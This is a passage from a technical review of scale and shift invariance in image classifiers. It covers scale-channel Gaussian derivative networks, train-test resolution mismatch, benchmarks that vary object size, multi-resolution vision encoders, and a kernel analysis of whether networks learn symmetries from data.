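The moving window instead failed because many window positions in an enlarged copy show only part of the digit. The loop of a large 9, for example, might get a high score as a 0. Such partial views do not appear in the smaller copies, so the maximum is taken over a mix of scores for parts of digits and scores for whole digits.

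The networks that pool over scales recognise digits at sizes far outside their training data, even though they learn by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2024), in *Scale generalisation properties of extended scale-covariant and scale-invariant Gaussian derivative networks*, suggest that networks generally fail at new sizes because gradient descent amounts to interpolating between training examples. They cite Pedro Domingos, who argued in 2020 that every model trained this way is approximately a kernel machine. If training does amount to interpolation, the architecture must determine which pictures count as close to each other.

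### The ends of the range

The proof of invariance needs infinitely many channels. With a finite number, a zoom brings new scores in at one end of the range and pushes old ones out at the other. In the made-up example, the answer changes if the score marked with a question mark exceeds 7. An average can change even if no single score is very high.

Jansson and Lindeberg recommend adding a few scale channels beyond each end of the relevant range of sizes. They also recommend training the network from scratch within the scale-channel design, so that it learns to give low scores to copies of the image that are far too large or too small. Starting from weights trained for another purpose gave considerably worse results over wide ranges of size.

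The spacing of the channels also matters. In their tests, reducing the step between channels from a factor of 2 to a factor of √2 raised accuracy significantly, but reducing it further to about 1.19 made very little difference. When they used fewer channels over a narrower range, the network recognised a correspondingly narrower range of sizes.

Pooling also cannot restore detail that the picture has lost. Jansson and Lindeberg trained networks on CIFAR-10 at its original size and tested them on pictures resized by factors from ½ to 2. At half size, a standard network classified about 40% of the pictures correctly, and the pooled networks classified over 70% correctly. At double size, accuracy was about 30% for the standard network and 50% for the pooled ones. Shrinking a 32 by 32 pixel picture destroys detail, and enlarging it pushes its borders out of the frame.

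They doubt that a single design could be fully invariant over the hundredfold range of sizes in natural scenes. Very distant and very close objects differ so much in visible detail that recognising them may require different methods.

### Filters made from Gaussian derivatives

The most recent work in this line resizes the filters. An ordinary three-by-three filter is a table of nine numbers, which has no exact version at 1.4 times the size. Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026), in *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, therefore build their filters from a smooth function that exists at any size, the Gaussian blur of width σ:

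g(u; σ) = exp(−|u|²/2σ²) / (2πσ²)

Its first derivatives respond to edges, and its second derivatives respond to bars and blobs. In two dimensions, a typical filter is

w = σ(C₁gₓ + C₂g_y) + σ²(C₃gₓₓ + 2C₄gₓ_y + C₅g_yy)

The subscripts of g show the directions in which it is differentiated. Training sets the five coefficients C, while the design fixes σ.

The factors σ and σ² keep the response constant when the picture and the filter grow together. Suppose brightness rises along a ramp by 10 steps per pixel. A first-derivative filter of width σ = 1 measures a slope of 10 and multiplies it by 1. In the picture at twice the size, the slope is 5 steps per pixel. A filter with σ = 2 measures 5 and multiplies it by 2, which again gives 10. Second derivatives fall to a quarter, and the factor σ² makes up for that. If M(u; σ) is the output of a layer for the original picture and M′ is its output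 for the picture enlarged by s, then

M′(su; sσ) = M(u; σ)

The relation carries over from one layer to the next if the widths in all layers grow by the same factor. Perzanowski and Lindeberg use 18 layers without subsampling, and the width increases with depth, so deeper layers respond to larger structures.

Earlier networks of this type had fewer layers. The 2026 design adds skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output:

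output = ReLU(x + w ∗ x)

In practice, each block contains two filters with another ReLU between them. Networks with skip connections are called residual networks, and these connections make it possible to train many layers. Adding a skip connection preserves equivariance because x and w ∗ x both grow with the picture, so their sum does too.

The full network has six scale channels with the same coefficients. Their initial widths range from about 0.35 to 2 pixels, increasing by a factor of √2 from one channel to the next. Each channel outputs the score at the central pixel, or the highest score at any position if objects may be off-centre. The network then pools these scores across the channels. Perzanowski and Lindeberg tried the maximum, the average and a smooth approximation to the maximum, and found the smooth approximation the most reliable.

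They prove invariance for a continuous range of widths. If the network instead has separate channels whose widths increase by factors of √2, the exact argument covers only zooms by √2, 2, 2√2 and so on, and it still fails at the smallest and largest widths because the number of channels is finite. A one per cent zoom falls between two channels, so even approximate invariance depends on neighbouring channels giving similar responses.

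### Results on clothing and photographs

Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained the network on pictures of one size and tested it at nine sizes from ½ to 2. They used three collections:

- Rescaled Fashion-MNIST has grey pictures of clothing on a black background. At the training size, the network was right 94.3% of the time. Accuracy stayed almost constant at the other sizes, apart from a small drop for the smallest pictures.
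- Rescaled CIFAR-10 reached 92.2–92.5% at the training size, depending on the type of pooling. This was about 7 percentage points above the earlier network without skip connections. At other sizes the advantage was up to about 12 points.
- Rescaled STL-10 has larger photographs of animals and vehicles, originally 96 by 96 pixels. Accuracy at the training size was 88.2–89.5%. With the maximum or its smooth version, it did not drop between sizes 1 and 2, but it fell by up to 9–11.5 points towards size ½.

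The CIFAR-10 test was easier in one respect than the 2021 test, because its 64-by-64-pixel frame fits the whole image at double size, whereas the older frame cut off the borders. On STL-10, Perzanowski and Lindeberg attribute the losses at small sizes to missing detail and perhaps to mirroring the image at its edges to fill the frame.

The networks also seem to work as intended. On CIFAR-10, the width of the channel that contributed most to the answer rose in proportion to the size of the test image. Learned features that merely happened to tolerate resizing would not explain this pattern.

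For comparison, Perzanowski and Lindeberg trained single-channel versions. On all three collections, these networks became much less accurate when objects differed in size from those in training, though the drop was smaller on STL-10, where the training photographs already show objects at various sizes. They have the same Gaussian filters and skip connections as the full design, so this comparison tests what the extra channels contribute. It does not show how an ordinary convolutional network would do on the same pictures.

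The best design also depends on the dataset. On STL-10, using the blurred brightness alongside the derivatives in every layer but the first raised accuracy by about 3 points at the training size and about 6 at double that size. On the other two datasets, the same change worsened results for small images.

### Accuracy against competing networks

Gaussian derivative networks are competitive at ordinary image sizes. On the original STL-10 pictures, a single-channel version with 2.1 million weights was right 89.4% of the time. A wide residual network with 11 million weights reached 88.5%, and the best competitor in the comparison, a scale-equivariant network called SESN-B that also has 11 million weights, reached 91.5%. The single-channel version lacks the channels that provide invariance to scale, so these figures don't show whether invariance reduces accuracy at ordinary sizes.

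Perzanowski and Lindeberg also compared the Gaussian derivative network, with its channels, to DISCO, a scale-equivariant network that Sosnovik and colleagues published in 2021. DISCO also applies filters at several sizes, and they ran its official code on their rescaled collections. On CIFAR-10, a large version of DISCO with about five times as many weights as the Gaussian derivative network was nearly 4 points more accurate at the training size. It became less accurate than the Gaussian derivative network once the test size differed from the training size by a factor of about √2, and its accuracy dropped most steeply for larger pictures.

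So a network can have equivariant layers and still generalise poorly to new sizes. But the comparison may be somewhat unfair to DISCO, because Perzanowski and Lindeberg mostly used its standard settings, although they tried other ranges of filter sizes without much success. On STL-10, the test pictures were also twice as wide as the training pictures, even where the objects were the same size. Cropping them to the training width raised the large DISCO network's accuracy at size 1 by about 6 points, but the network still did poorly at larger sizes.

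On two small collections of traffic signs and aerial photographs, with 25 training pictures per class, the Gaussian derivative network kept its accuracy across object sizes better than three other networks, SESN, DISCO and PixelPool. This held whether the training objects were small, medium or large.

### The evidence on natural images

Rescaled CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures, but they show little detail. Rescaled STL-10 has the highest-resolution photographs in these tests, but only 11,600 of them in ten classes, with 7,000 for training. Its photographs come from ImageNet, but Perzanowski and Lindeberg did not train or test the network on the full ImageNet collection. They also removed about a tenth of the STL-10 pictures, mainly because of artificial borders, blur, poor lighting, or objects that were far off-centre or largely hidden. The tests therefore show that scale generalisation is possible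 on fairly clean photographs over a fourfold range of sizes, but not whether the design would match the accuracy of leading classifiers on a thousand classes.

Larger tests may be difficult because the computation needed for training grows with the number of channels. On STL-10, memory limits forced Perzanowski and Lindeberg to train on only 17 images at a time. They found that they could save computation by training a single channel first and using its weights as the starting point for all six. They could also save computation by adding more closely spaced channels only after training, which improved results slightly.

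The published accuracies are averages over all test pictures at a given size. An average can stay constant while the network's answers to individual pictures change, if as many become right as become wrong. The flat curves therefore do not show how often a one per cent zoom changes a photograph's label. Azulay and Weiss measured how often labels changed for ordinary networks when they enlarged pictures by one pixel.

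A photograph may also contain several objects of different sizes, and a single score per label cannot describe them all. Perzanowski and Lindeberg therefore replaced the final pooling with a search for local maxima across both position and scale. They applied the network trained on STL-10 to three photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. In a photograph of a cat in front of a car, the wide channels responded most strongly to the car and the narrow ones to the cat, although the training pictures had only one label each.

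## What zooming changes in photographs: object size, resolution and field of view

Jansson and Lindeberg tested enlarged digits on a plain black background, with no surrounding scene. Zooming a photograph can change three things: how many pixels the object covers, how much detail those pixels carry, and how much of the surrounding scene is visible. Many tests of "scale" or "resolution" change two of these at once.

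### One photograph, enlarged in three ways

A dog might be 400 pixels wide in a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. A network that takes 224 by 224 pixel inputs usually receives a reduced copy, in which the dog is about 90 pixels wide. There are three ways to double that width.

| Processing | Dog's width | Detail on the dog | Scene visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the whole photograph to 224 × 224 | 90 pixels | Baseline | All |
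| Cut out the central 500 × 500 and reduce it to 224 × 224 | 179 pixels | Twice as fine | A quarter |
| Reduce the whole photograph to 448 × 448 | 179 pixels | Twice as fine | All |
| Enlarge the 224 × 224 copy to 448 × 448 | 179 pixels | Baseline | All |

The random crops used in training work like the central cut-out. Tests at a higher resolution use a larger copy of the whole photograph. Enlarging a small copy adds pixels by interpolation but no detail. The large digits in MNIST Large Scale are made this way.

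In all these cases, the dog and its surroundings grow together. To change the dog's size without changing the garden behind it, researchers have to render the dog or paste it in.

### Objects look larger in training than in testing

Standard training and testing procedures prepare photographs differently. During training, the software cuts a random rectangle out of the photograph and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. During testing, it resizes the whole photograph so that the shorter side is 256 pixels, then takes the central 224 by 224 square. In *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) calculated how this difference affects the apparent size of objects.

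An object of height R at a distance Z from the camera has a height in the photograph of

r = fR/Z

Here f is the focal length, measured in pixels. Most cameras have a field of view of 40 to 60 degrees, so f is roughly proportional to the size of the photograph: f = k√(HW), where H and W are its height and width in pixels and k is close to 1. If r₁ stands for R/Z, then r = k√(HW) r₁.

Suppose the photograph is square and the training crop is a square with σ times its side length. Resizing the crop to K_train pixels multiplies every length by K_train/(σ√(HW)). In testing, resizing the whole photograph to K_image pixels multiplies every length by K_image/√(HW). The apparent sizes are therefore

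r_train = k K_train r₁/σ

r_test = k K_image r₁

and their ratio is

r_test/r_train = σ K_image/K_train

The software picks the crop's share of the area, σ², at random from about 0.08 to 1, with all values equally likely. So σ lies between 0.28 and 1, and larger values are more common. Its average is

F = ⅔ × (1³ − 0.28³)/(1² − 0.28²) ≈ 0.71

Multiplying by 256/224 gives a ratio of about 0.8, so an object in a test picture is on average about four-fifths of its size in training. It is about a third of the size it would be in the smallest training crops.

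### Testing with more pixels

If objects appear at 0.8 times their training size, enlarging the test pictures by a factor of 1.25 should correct the mismatch. For a network trained at 224 pixels, that means testing at 280 pixels. Touvron and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 at several sizes, showing it the same part of each photograph every time.

| Test size in pixels | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
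| 64 | 29.4% |
| 128 | 65.4% |
| 224 | 77.0% |
| 256 | 78.0% |
| 288 | 78.4% |
| 320 | 78.3% |
| 384 | 77.7% |
| 448 | 76.6% |

Accuracy was highest at 288 pixels, close to the prediction. But a larger copy also contains more detail, which could have raised accuracy by itself. Touvron and colleagues therefore trained another network on random crops of a fixed size, without the random enlargement. Its accuracy rose only slightly, from 74.6% at 224 pixels to 75.2% at 256, the best of the sizes they tried, and fell to 71.7% at 384. This network had access to the extra detail too, so most of the original gain probably came from correcting the size of objects.

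Accuracy can fall sharply even when images gain detail. A network trained at 64 pixels classified 63.2% of images correctly at that size and 68.2% at 128 pixels, but only 13.0% at 448, although the larger images contained everything visible in the small ones.

Other results suggest that detail also matters. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also varied the test size. On ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed in unusual poses and cluttered rooms, choosing the best size raised accuracy significantly for most networks. On ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged pictures stored at 224 pixels, the best test size was often the training size. Enlarging those pictures makes the objects bigger without adding detail, so if object size alone mattered, accuracy should have improved there too. However, enlarging also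 magnifies the noise and blur, which may cancel the benefit.

When Touvron and colleagues increased the test image size one pixel at a time, accuracy jumped up and down, with drops at multiples of 32 and a large one just after 256. ResNet-50 subsamples by a total factor of 32, so one extra pixel at these points adds a row and a column to its last feature maps.

### What reaches the last layer

Changing the input size also changes how many values global average pooling averages. For an input of 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-50's last feature maps are 7 by 7, so pooling averages 49 values per map. For an input of 64 by 64, the maps are 2 by 2, so it averages four.

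Pooling averages four values at 64 pixels and 49 at 224, and an average of fewer values varies more. At 64 pixels, 29.8% of the pooled values were exactly zero, compared with 0.5% at 224, and 11.9% were above 2, compared with 1.2%. At 448 pixels, where pooling averages 196 values, the pooled values were less spread out. The last layer was trained on the pooled values that occur at 224 pixels, so at other sizes it receives inputs outside the range it learned to handle.

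Touvron and colleagues first tried a formula that mapped the new distribution of pooled values back to the old one, but accuracy did not improve. Brief fine-tuning worked better. They retrained only the classification layer and the last batch normalisation, a step that rescales each feature using averages collected during training. The training pictures had the new size and the same central cropping as in testing.

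At 384 pixels, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 77.7% to 79.0%. A network trained at 384 pixels from the start reached only 78.2% and took 349 hours to train instead of 152. At the original 224 pixels, fine-tuning added just 0.1 points, so longer training alone does not explain the gain at 384.

Fine-tuning helped much less with small pictures. At 64 pixels, it raised accuracy from 29.4% to 41.7%, while the network trained at that size reached 63.2%. The small pictures evidently contain enough information for a much better result, but the earlier layers, which fine-tuning left unchanged, do not extract it.

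### Later tests of the size mismatch

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, trained one network at several resolutions, with separate batch normalisation for each. Adding 96-pixel pictures to training at 224 pixels makes the average training object smaller, and so closer in size to the objects in tests at 224. For tests at 96 pixels, adding the larger pictures widens the size mismatch between training and test objects. With ResNet18, accuracy rose by 1.6 points at 224 pixels and fell by 0.8 at 96, as the size mismatch predicts.

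Wang and colleagues then added a training step to make the network's outputs at different resolutions more similar. The network still labelled 3.4% of the test pictures correctly at 96 pixels but wrongly at 192.

In a follow-up with the same main title, *Fixing the Train-Test Resolution Discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) applied the fine-tuning to EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks. Among versions trained with extra pictures, the smallest network's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.2%, but the largest network's rose only from 88.4% to 88.5%. The larger versions had also trained at higher resolutions, so the shrinking gain does not show that network size alone increases tolerance.

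### Searching for the best zoom

A different experiment tested how many errors good framing would remove. *ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) resized every test picture to 36 sizes, from 10 to 1,024 pixels on the shorter side, and cut a 224 by 224 window at nine positions in each, giving 324 versions of each picture. Where the resized picture was smaller than the window, black filled the rest. Zooming in therefore removed scenery, while zooming out kept it but reduced the detail.

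Taesiri and colleagues counted a picture as correct if the network labelled at least one version of it correctly. By this measure, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 96.8%, and that of AlexNet, published in 2012, rose from 56.2% to 90.0%. They suggest that much of the progress in newer classifiers may come from better implicit zooming rather than better features.

But with 324 attempts, some successes come from luck. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would score 32.4%, and a real network does not guess among all of them. If its top candidates are three breeds of dog, a few different crops may be enough to produce the right one. With only 36 versions, where random guessing would score 3.6%, ResNet-50 still reached 94.5%, but Taesiri and colleagues had selected those 36 by checking which versions produced correct answers. A suitable framing therefore usually exists, but a program would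 have to find it without knowing the label.

A fixed zoom can be applied to every image without knowing the correct labels. Enlarging every picture in ImageNet-A and keeping only the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet networks had misclassified, so almost any change in how the images are prepared would probably raise accuracy somewhat.

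Zooming in on the centre made all the networks trained on ImageNet more accurate, but not CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures from the internet. According to Taesiri and colleagues, CLIP does best when enough background is visible and does poorly on tightly cropped objects. Losing the background can evidently harm CLIP's accuracy more than a larger object improves it.

### Changing the object and keeping the scene

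In *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) placed computer models of 2,700 objects from 54 classes in front of photographic backgrounds, so that they could change an object's size without changing the scene behind it. They further trained 11 pretrained networks on objects at one standard size, position and angle. Then they tested the networks on new objects from the same classes, varying one property at a time.

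| Part of the network retrained | Accuracy in the standard setting | Change when size varies | Change when position varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 72.3% | −22.7 points | −5.8 points |
| All layers | 82.7% | −20.2 points | −6.4 points |

Changing an object's size was more than three times as damaging as changing its position. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this is because ordinary augmentation imitates changes in position better than changes in size. Shifting a training picture is a good substitute for moving the object, but enlarging the picture also enlarges the background, so it is a poor substitute for a larger object in an unchanged scene.

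Training the networks on more sizes helped, but a fairly large gap remained even when half the training pictures differed from the standard size. The gap has more than one cause. A smaller object has less detail and leaves more background visible, and changing the background alone reduced accuracy about as much as changing the size.

*SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) avoids the artificial look of computer models by pasting real photographs of 614 objects onto backgrounds, at sizes from 1% to 100% of the picture. It compares two versions of ResNet-50, one with batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages stored during training, and one with group normalisation, which calculates the averages from the current picture. The batch version was more accurate when the object covered at least 40% of the picture, and the group version was more accurate on smaller objects.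 The choice of normalisation has no obvious connection to geometry, but it can change which object sizes a network handles best.

### Shrinking pictures for 20 classifiers

The study of 20 pretrained classifiers, *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, summarises each network's tolerance to shrinking in one number. If A(s) is the accuracy on pictures reduced to a fraction s of their normal size, the characteristic scale is the smallest s for which

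A(s)/A(1) ≥ τ

The threshold τ is the share of its normal accuracy that the network must keep. A lower characteristic scale therefore means greater tolerance.

More accurate networks were more tolerant, with a correlation of −0.89 between normal accuracy and characteristic scale. The fitted line predicts a characteristic scale of 0.74 for a network with 70% accuracy and 0.61 for one with 80%. The correlation stayed between −0.85 and −0.92 with any one family of networks left out.

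Accuracy alone accounted for 79.2% of the variation in characteristic scale, and adding the number of weights raised this only to 79.3%. Larger networks were more tolerant on average, but when two networks had the same accuracy, the larger one was hardly more tolerant. The study did not vary how the networks were trained, so a better training method could have improved both accuracy and tolerance.

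The study does not give a value for τ or specify how the networks received the reduced pictures. The software might have enlarged them back to the normal size, which removes detail but leaves the object's width in pixels unchanged. It might have surrounded them with black, which removes detail and makes the object smaller, or fed them in as smaller inputs, which also changes the values after pooling. The correlation is therefore good evidence about tolerance to shrinking in general, but not about object size in particular.

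### Encoders that accept many resolutions

Systems that answer questions about pictures usually contain an encoder, a network that turns the picture into a list of vectors for a language model to use. Most recent encoders are vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches. A larger picture has more patches, and each additional patch needs a position code.

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind image encoder whose NaFlex variant handles several resolutions with one set of weights. The software resizes each picture to fit a chosen number of patches, nearly preserving its proportions, and stretches a learned 16 by 16 grid of position codes to match the patch grid. Training switches at random between limits of 128, 256, 576, 784 and 1,024 patches. For a square picture, going from 256 to 1,024 patches doubles the width of every object in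 pixels.

Tschannen and colleagues report that NaFlex works fairly well at resolutions between those used in training but "does not extrapolate well" beyond them. This matches Jansson and Lindeberg's results with digits.

Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) calculates position information from coordinates instead of learning a separate code for each patch. The coordinates normally run from −1 to 1 across the picture, whatever its resolution. During training, the software multiplies them by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 so that the network does not depend on one spacing between patches. This does not change the size of objects in the picture.

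DINOv3 first trains on 256-pixel images, then for 10,000 steps on larger crops of 512 and 768 pixels and smaller ones of 112 to 336. This extra stage, for which *DINOv3* cites Touvron and colleagues, gave a small gain on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, accuracy improved at high resolutions but fell slightly at low ones.

Accuracy is nearly the same at every resolution. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports 86.4% on ImageNet at 256 pixels and 86.7% at 768 for a large DINOv3 model. However, the test used a separately trained classification layer for each resolution, much as Touvron and colleagues retrained theirs, so it shows that the encoder's output remains useful at each resolution but doesn't show that one fixed classifier would give the same answers at all of them. The test also enlarged whole pictures, so it did not cover the case Ibrahim and colleagues found difficult,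 in which an object takes up a different share of the frame.

The benefit of extra detail depends on the task, because small print becomes unreadable at low resolution while a dog usually remains recognisable. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares 224-pixel and 384-pixel versions of a SigLIP 2 encoder, each connected to the same language model. The higher resolution raised the score for questions about documents from 15.7 to 24.6, and for reading text in photographs from 37.6 to 46.6. The score for general questions about pictures rose only from 66.9 to 67.9.

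Some systems no longer resize every picture to a standard size. *Native Visual Understanding* (2025) describes one that encodes pictures at their original resolution, so larger pictures produce more patches. The models in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) use NaFlex to do this for small pictures and cut large ones into tiles. Keeping the original resolution preserves detail but brings back a source of variation that resizing removes. In Touvron and colleagues' formulas, the photograph's dimensions cancel out only because the software resizes it. Without resizing, if two cameras photograph the same scene at 500 and 1,000 pixels wide, a dog in the second photograph is twice as many pixels wide as in the first, and the encoder has to learn that both are the same animal.

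## Whether learned invariance carries over to new classes and images

A network trained on dogs of many sizes could learn that size is irrelevant for dogs, or that size is irrelevant for everything. The two rules give the same answers on dogs but differ on animals that the training set shows at only one size, and on pictures unlike any in the training set.

Azulay and Weiss call a classifier fully invariant to shifts if it gives the same answer for any pattern and its shifted copy. A partially invariant classifier does so only for training patterns and patterns similar to them.

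Their example of full invariance is a classifier that uses only the power spectrum of a picture. Every picture is a sum of ripples of different widths and directions, and the power spectrum records how strong each ripple is but not where its crests lie. If X(k) is the Fourier coefficient for ripple k in a row of n pixels, a cyclic shift by t pixels turns it into

X(k) · e^(−2πikt/n)

The second factor has absolute value 1, so the strength |X(k)|² stays the same for photographs and random noise alike. But the classifier loses information. A picture turned upside down has the same power spectrum as the original, so the classifier could not tell a 6 from a 9 of the same shape.

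Their example of partial invariance is a support vector machine trained on correctly labelled copies of each picture, shifted to every position. It therefore labels those pictures the same way wherever they appear, but nothing in its training makes it do the same for a new picture.

### Photographers' habits

Networks usually train on random crops, which show each training picture at many positions and sizes. Azulay and Weiss argue that this need not make a network fully invariant, because training only optimizes for correct answers on the training pictures. A network can reach zero training error even if its invariance extends to little beyond those pictures.

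How much it matters whether learned invariance carries over depends on how varied the pictures are. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes in ImageNet's Tibetan terrier pictures to measure each dog's position and, from the distance between the eyes, its size. Almost every picture was a close-up with the face in the centre. They found a strong bias in position and size across ImageNet's other categories too, and call it the photographer's bias.

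In Azulay and Weiss's one-pixel tests with a small picture on a black background, the networks' answers gradually became less stable as the picture shrank. A one-pixel change altered the answer about 10% of the time when the picture nearly filled the frame, at about 220 pixels, and about 30% of the time for the newer networks at 100 pixels. A small picture on black is unusual in several ways at once, so they also ran a test that used only ordinary crops.

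For this test, they measured how typical each of 1,000 random test pictures was:

- They passed the picture through ResNet50 and recorded the feature values after global average pooling.
- They computed the normalised correlation between these values and those of every picture in the ImageNet training set.
- They averaged the ten highest correlations.

A terrier photographed close up scores high. The same dog seen from a distance, among other objects, scores low.

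A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical pictures, but it did so almost 30% of the time for the least typical. Three networks gave similar curves, although the typicality scores came from only one of them. Networks with Zhang's blur showed the same pattern, with the answer changing up to 20% of the time on atypical pictures.

This is a correlation, and atypical pictures are probably also harder to classify. When a network gives two labels nearly equal probability, almost any change to the picture can switch its answer. Near-ties don't explain the whole effect, because the probability of the original label also moved much more on atypical pictures. However, the experiment did not vary typicality while holding difficulty constant.

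The result is also compatible with networks generalising between images that are far apart in pixel space. Two close-ups of different terriers, for example, can be far apart in pixel distance and still have similar features. The learned invariance extends to images with similar features but no further, so the next question is whether training can make an image and its transformed version have similar features whatever the image shows.

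### One digit without its upright pose

In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2025) designed a test in which the training set contains examples of a rule but leaves out one case. They rotated every MNIST digit to eight angles, 45 degrees apart. The training set included nine of the ten digit classes at all eight angles, and the tenth, say the 5, at every angle except upright.

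A network that had learned rotation from the other nine digits would recognise an upright 5. Perin and Deny trained a multilayer perceptron (a network whose layers are fully connected), a convolutional network and a small vision transformer, and repeated the experiment with each digit as the incomplete one. All three did about as well on held-back pictures in familiar poses as on their training pictures, but considerably worse on the missing pose.

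Networks sometimes begin to generalise suddenly, long after they have fitted their training data, which researchers call grokking. Perin and Deny therefore trained for more than 1,000 passes through the data, but accuracy on the missing pose did not improve. Using more closely spaced angles helped, and with enough of them all three networks recognised the missing pose. The improvement was gradual, with no point at which a network seemed to have learned the rule.

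### Wide networks as kernel machines

Their explanation treats a trained network as a kernel machine, a learner that labels a picture by its similarity to the training examples.

Suppose a training step adjusts the weights to raise the network's score on a picture x′. The same adjustment also changes the score on another picture x. How much it does so is a measure of similarity between the two, the neural tangent kernel:

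k(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how strongly the score on x responds to each weight. In a very wide network, no weight has to move far during training, so these responses hardly change. Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that in the limit of infinite width, k stays constant throughout training. The trained network's average prediction, over random starting weights, is then that of kernel regression:

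f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

The coefficients αᵢ take the values that reproduce the labels of the training pictures xᵢ.

The architecture fixes k before training starts, so training on nine rotating digits can change the coefficients but cannot make an upright 5 and a tilted 5 count as any more similar.

### The table of similarities

A digit and its rotated copies form an orbit. For a perceptron, the similarity k between two pictures depends only on their dot product, provided all pictures have the same sum of squared pixel values. Rotating both pictures by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, apart from interpolation errors, so the similarity between two pictures in an orbit depends only on the difference between their rotation angles.

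The table of similarities is therefore a circulant matrix, meaning that each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. With four copies at right angles, for example, the first row might be 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5, and the second would then be 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.2.

Perin and Deny interleave the N pictures in this orbit with N from the orbit of a digit in another class, in the order A₀, B₀, A₁, B₁ and so on. The A pictures have the label +1 and the B pictures −1. If the whole 2N × 2N table K is circulant, its eigenvectors are waves around the circle. Multiplying one of these waves by K only scales it by a number λ, its eigenvalue. The alternating labels form the highest-frequency wave possible on 2N points, and λ_N is its eigenvalue.

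Perin and Deny now remove one picture from training. Their Proposition 4 gives the error of kernel regression on that picture:

ε = (1/λ_N) / ⟨1/λ⟩

The angle brackets stand for the average over all 2N waves. If the true label is +1, the prediction is 1 − ε, so the classifier is right when ε is below 1.

The proof takes a few lines. Kernel regression fills the gap with the value that minimises yᵀK⁻¹y, where y is the complete list of labels. Write y = a − εδ, where a is the list of true labels and δ is 1 at the gap and 0 elsewhere. The quantity to minimise is then

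aᵀK⁻¹a − 2ε δᵀK⁻¹a + ε² δᵀK⁻¹δ

It is smallest at ε = δᵀK⁻¹a / δᵀK⁻¹δ. Since a is a wave with eigenvalue λ_N, the numerator is 1/λ_N. The denominator is a diagonal entry of K⁻¹, which for a circulant matrix equals the average of 1/λ.

### The smallest cases

With one picture per class and a similarity of c between them, the eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c. The alternating wave has the eigenvalue 1 − c, and the average of the inverses is 1/(1 − c²), so

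ε = (1 − c²)/(1 − c) = 1 + c

A direct calculation gives the same result. The only training picture has the label −1, so the prediction for the missing picture is −c, which is 1 + c away from the correct value of +1. The model cannot label the missing picture correctly without another view of its class in training.

Success is possible with just two pictures per class. Let c be the similarity between neighbours from different classes, and d the similarity between the two views of the same digit. The first row of the table is 1, c, d, c. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2c + d, 1 − d (twice) and, for the alternating wave, 1 − 2c + d. The values of c and d below are made up.

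| Similarity to the other class (c) | Similarity to its own class (d) | Error ε | Prediction (correct: +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | −1.51 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row of the table, the missing picture is more similar to the other digit than to the second view of its own digit, and the classifier gets it wrong. In the second row, it is more similar to the second view of its own digit, and the classifier gets it right. Because the missing picture has two neighbours from the other class, d has to be more than slightly larger than c. With c = 0.2, it has to exceed about 0.285.

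### Why success is still local

Perin and Deny conclude that a network handles the missing pose if the classes are far enough apart and the orbit is dense enough. In the four-picture example, moving the classes apart lowers c. A denser orbit puts views of the same digit closer to the gap, which has much the same effect as raising d.

They first checked this with a Gaussian kernel and two parallel rings of points, one per class. Moving the rings farther apart raised λ_N, which lowered the error. Adding points to each ring also lowered the error, because many of the intermediate waves then had eigenvalues close to zero, which made the average of 1/λ very large.

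Both conditions describe how close the missing picture is, as measured by the kernel, to examples of its own class and of others, so generalisation that depends on them is local. A nearest-neighbour classifier also benefits from well-separated classes and closely spaced examples. The formula has no term for what the network could have learned about rotation from other digits. In the experiment with ten digits, the upright pictures of the other nine count as examples of classes the missing picture could be mistaken for, not as evidence about how a 5 looks when turned.

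For perceptrons, closeness under the kernel is also related to pixel distance. Across pairs of MNIST digits, λ_N rose with the pixel distance between the centres of the two orbits. The average of 1/λ rose as the orbits became tighter, that is, as the rotated copies of each digit lay closer to their common centre. A perfectly round 0 has an orbit of zero size, because rotating it does not change the image.

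Real digits do not exactly meet the formula's assumptions. Two orbits are seldom evenly interleaved, and some digits change more than others when rotated. Perin and Deny therefore averaged the similarities along the diagonals of the table to make it circulant. The formula still tracked the exact error of kernel regression across pairs of digits, and it agreed qualitatively with the errors of perceptrons of ordinary width trained in the usual way.

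They extended the method to all ten classes, with 13 original digits per class, by comparing each orbit with those of every other class. This reproduced how a trained perceptron's accuracy rose with the number of angles. With several originals per class, however, the formula only roughly predicted the size of the error.

The theory also covers convolutional networks. If the last layer is fully connected, the table for a shifted digit is circulant but its entries differ, so the network does not reliably generalise even to a missing shift. With global average pooling and no subsampling, all shifted copies of a digit are equally similar to one another. This is the case d = 1 in the last row of the table above, where the error is zero, consistent with the proof that such a network is fully invariant to shifts.

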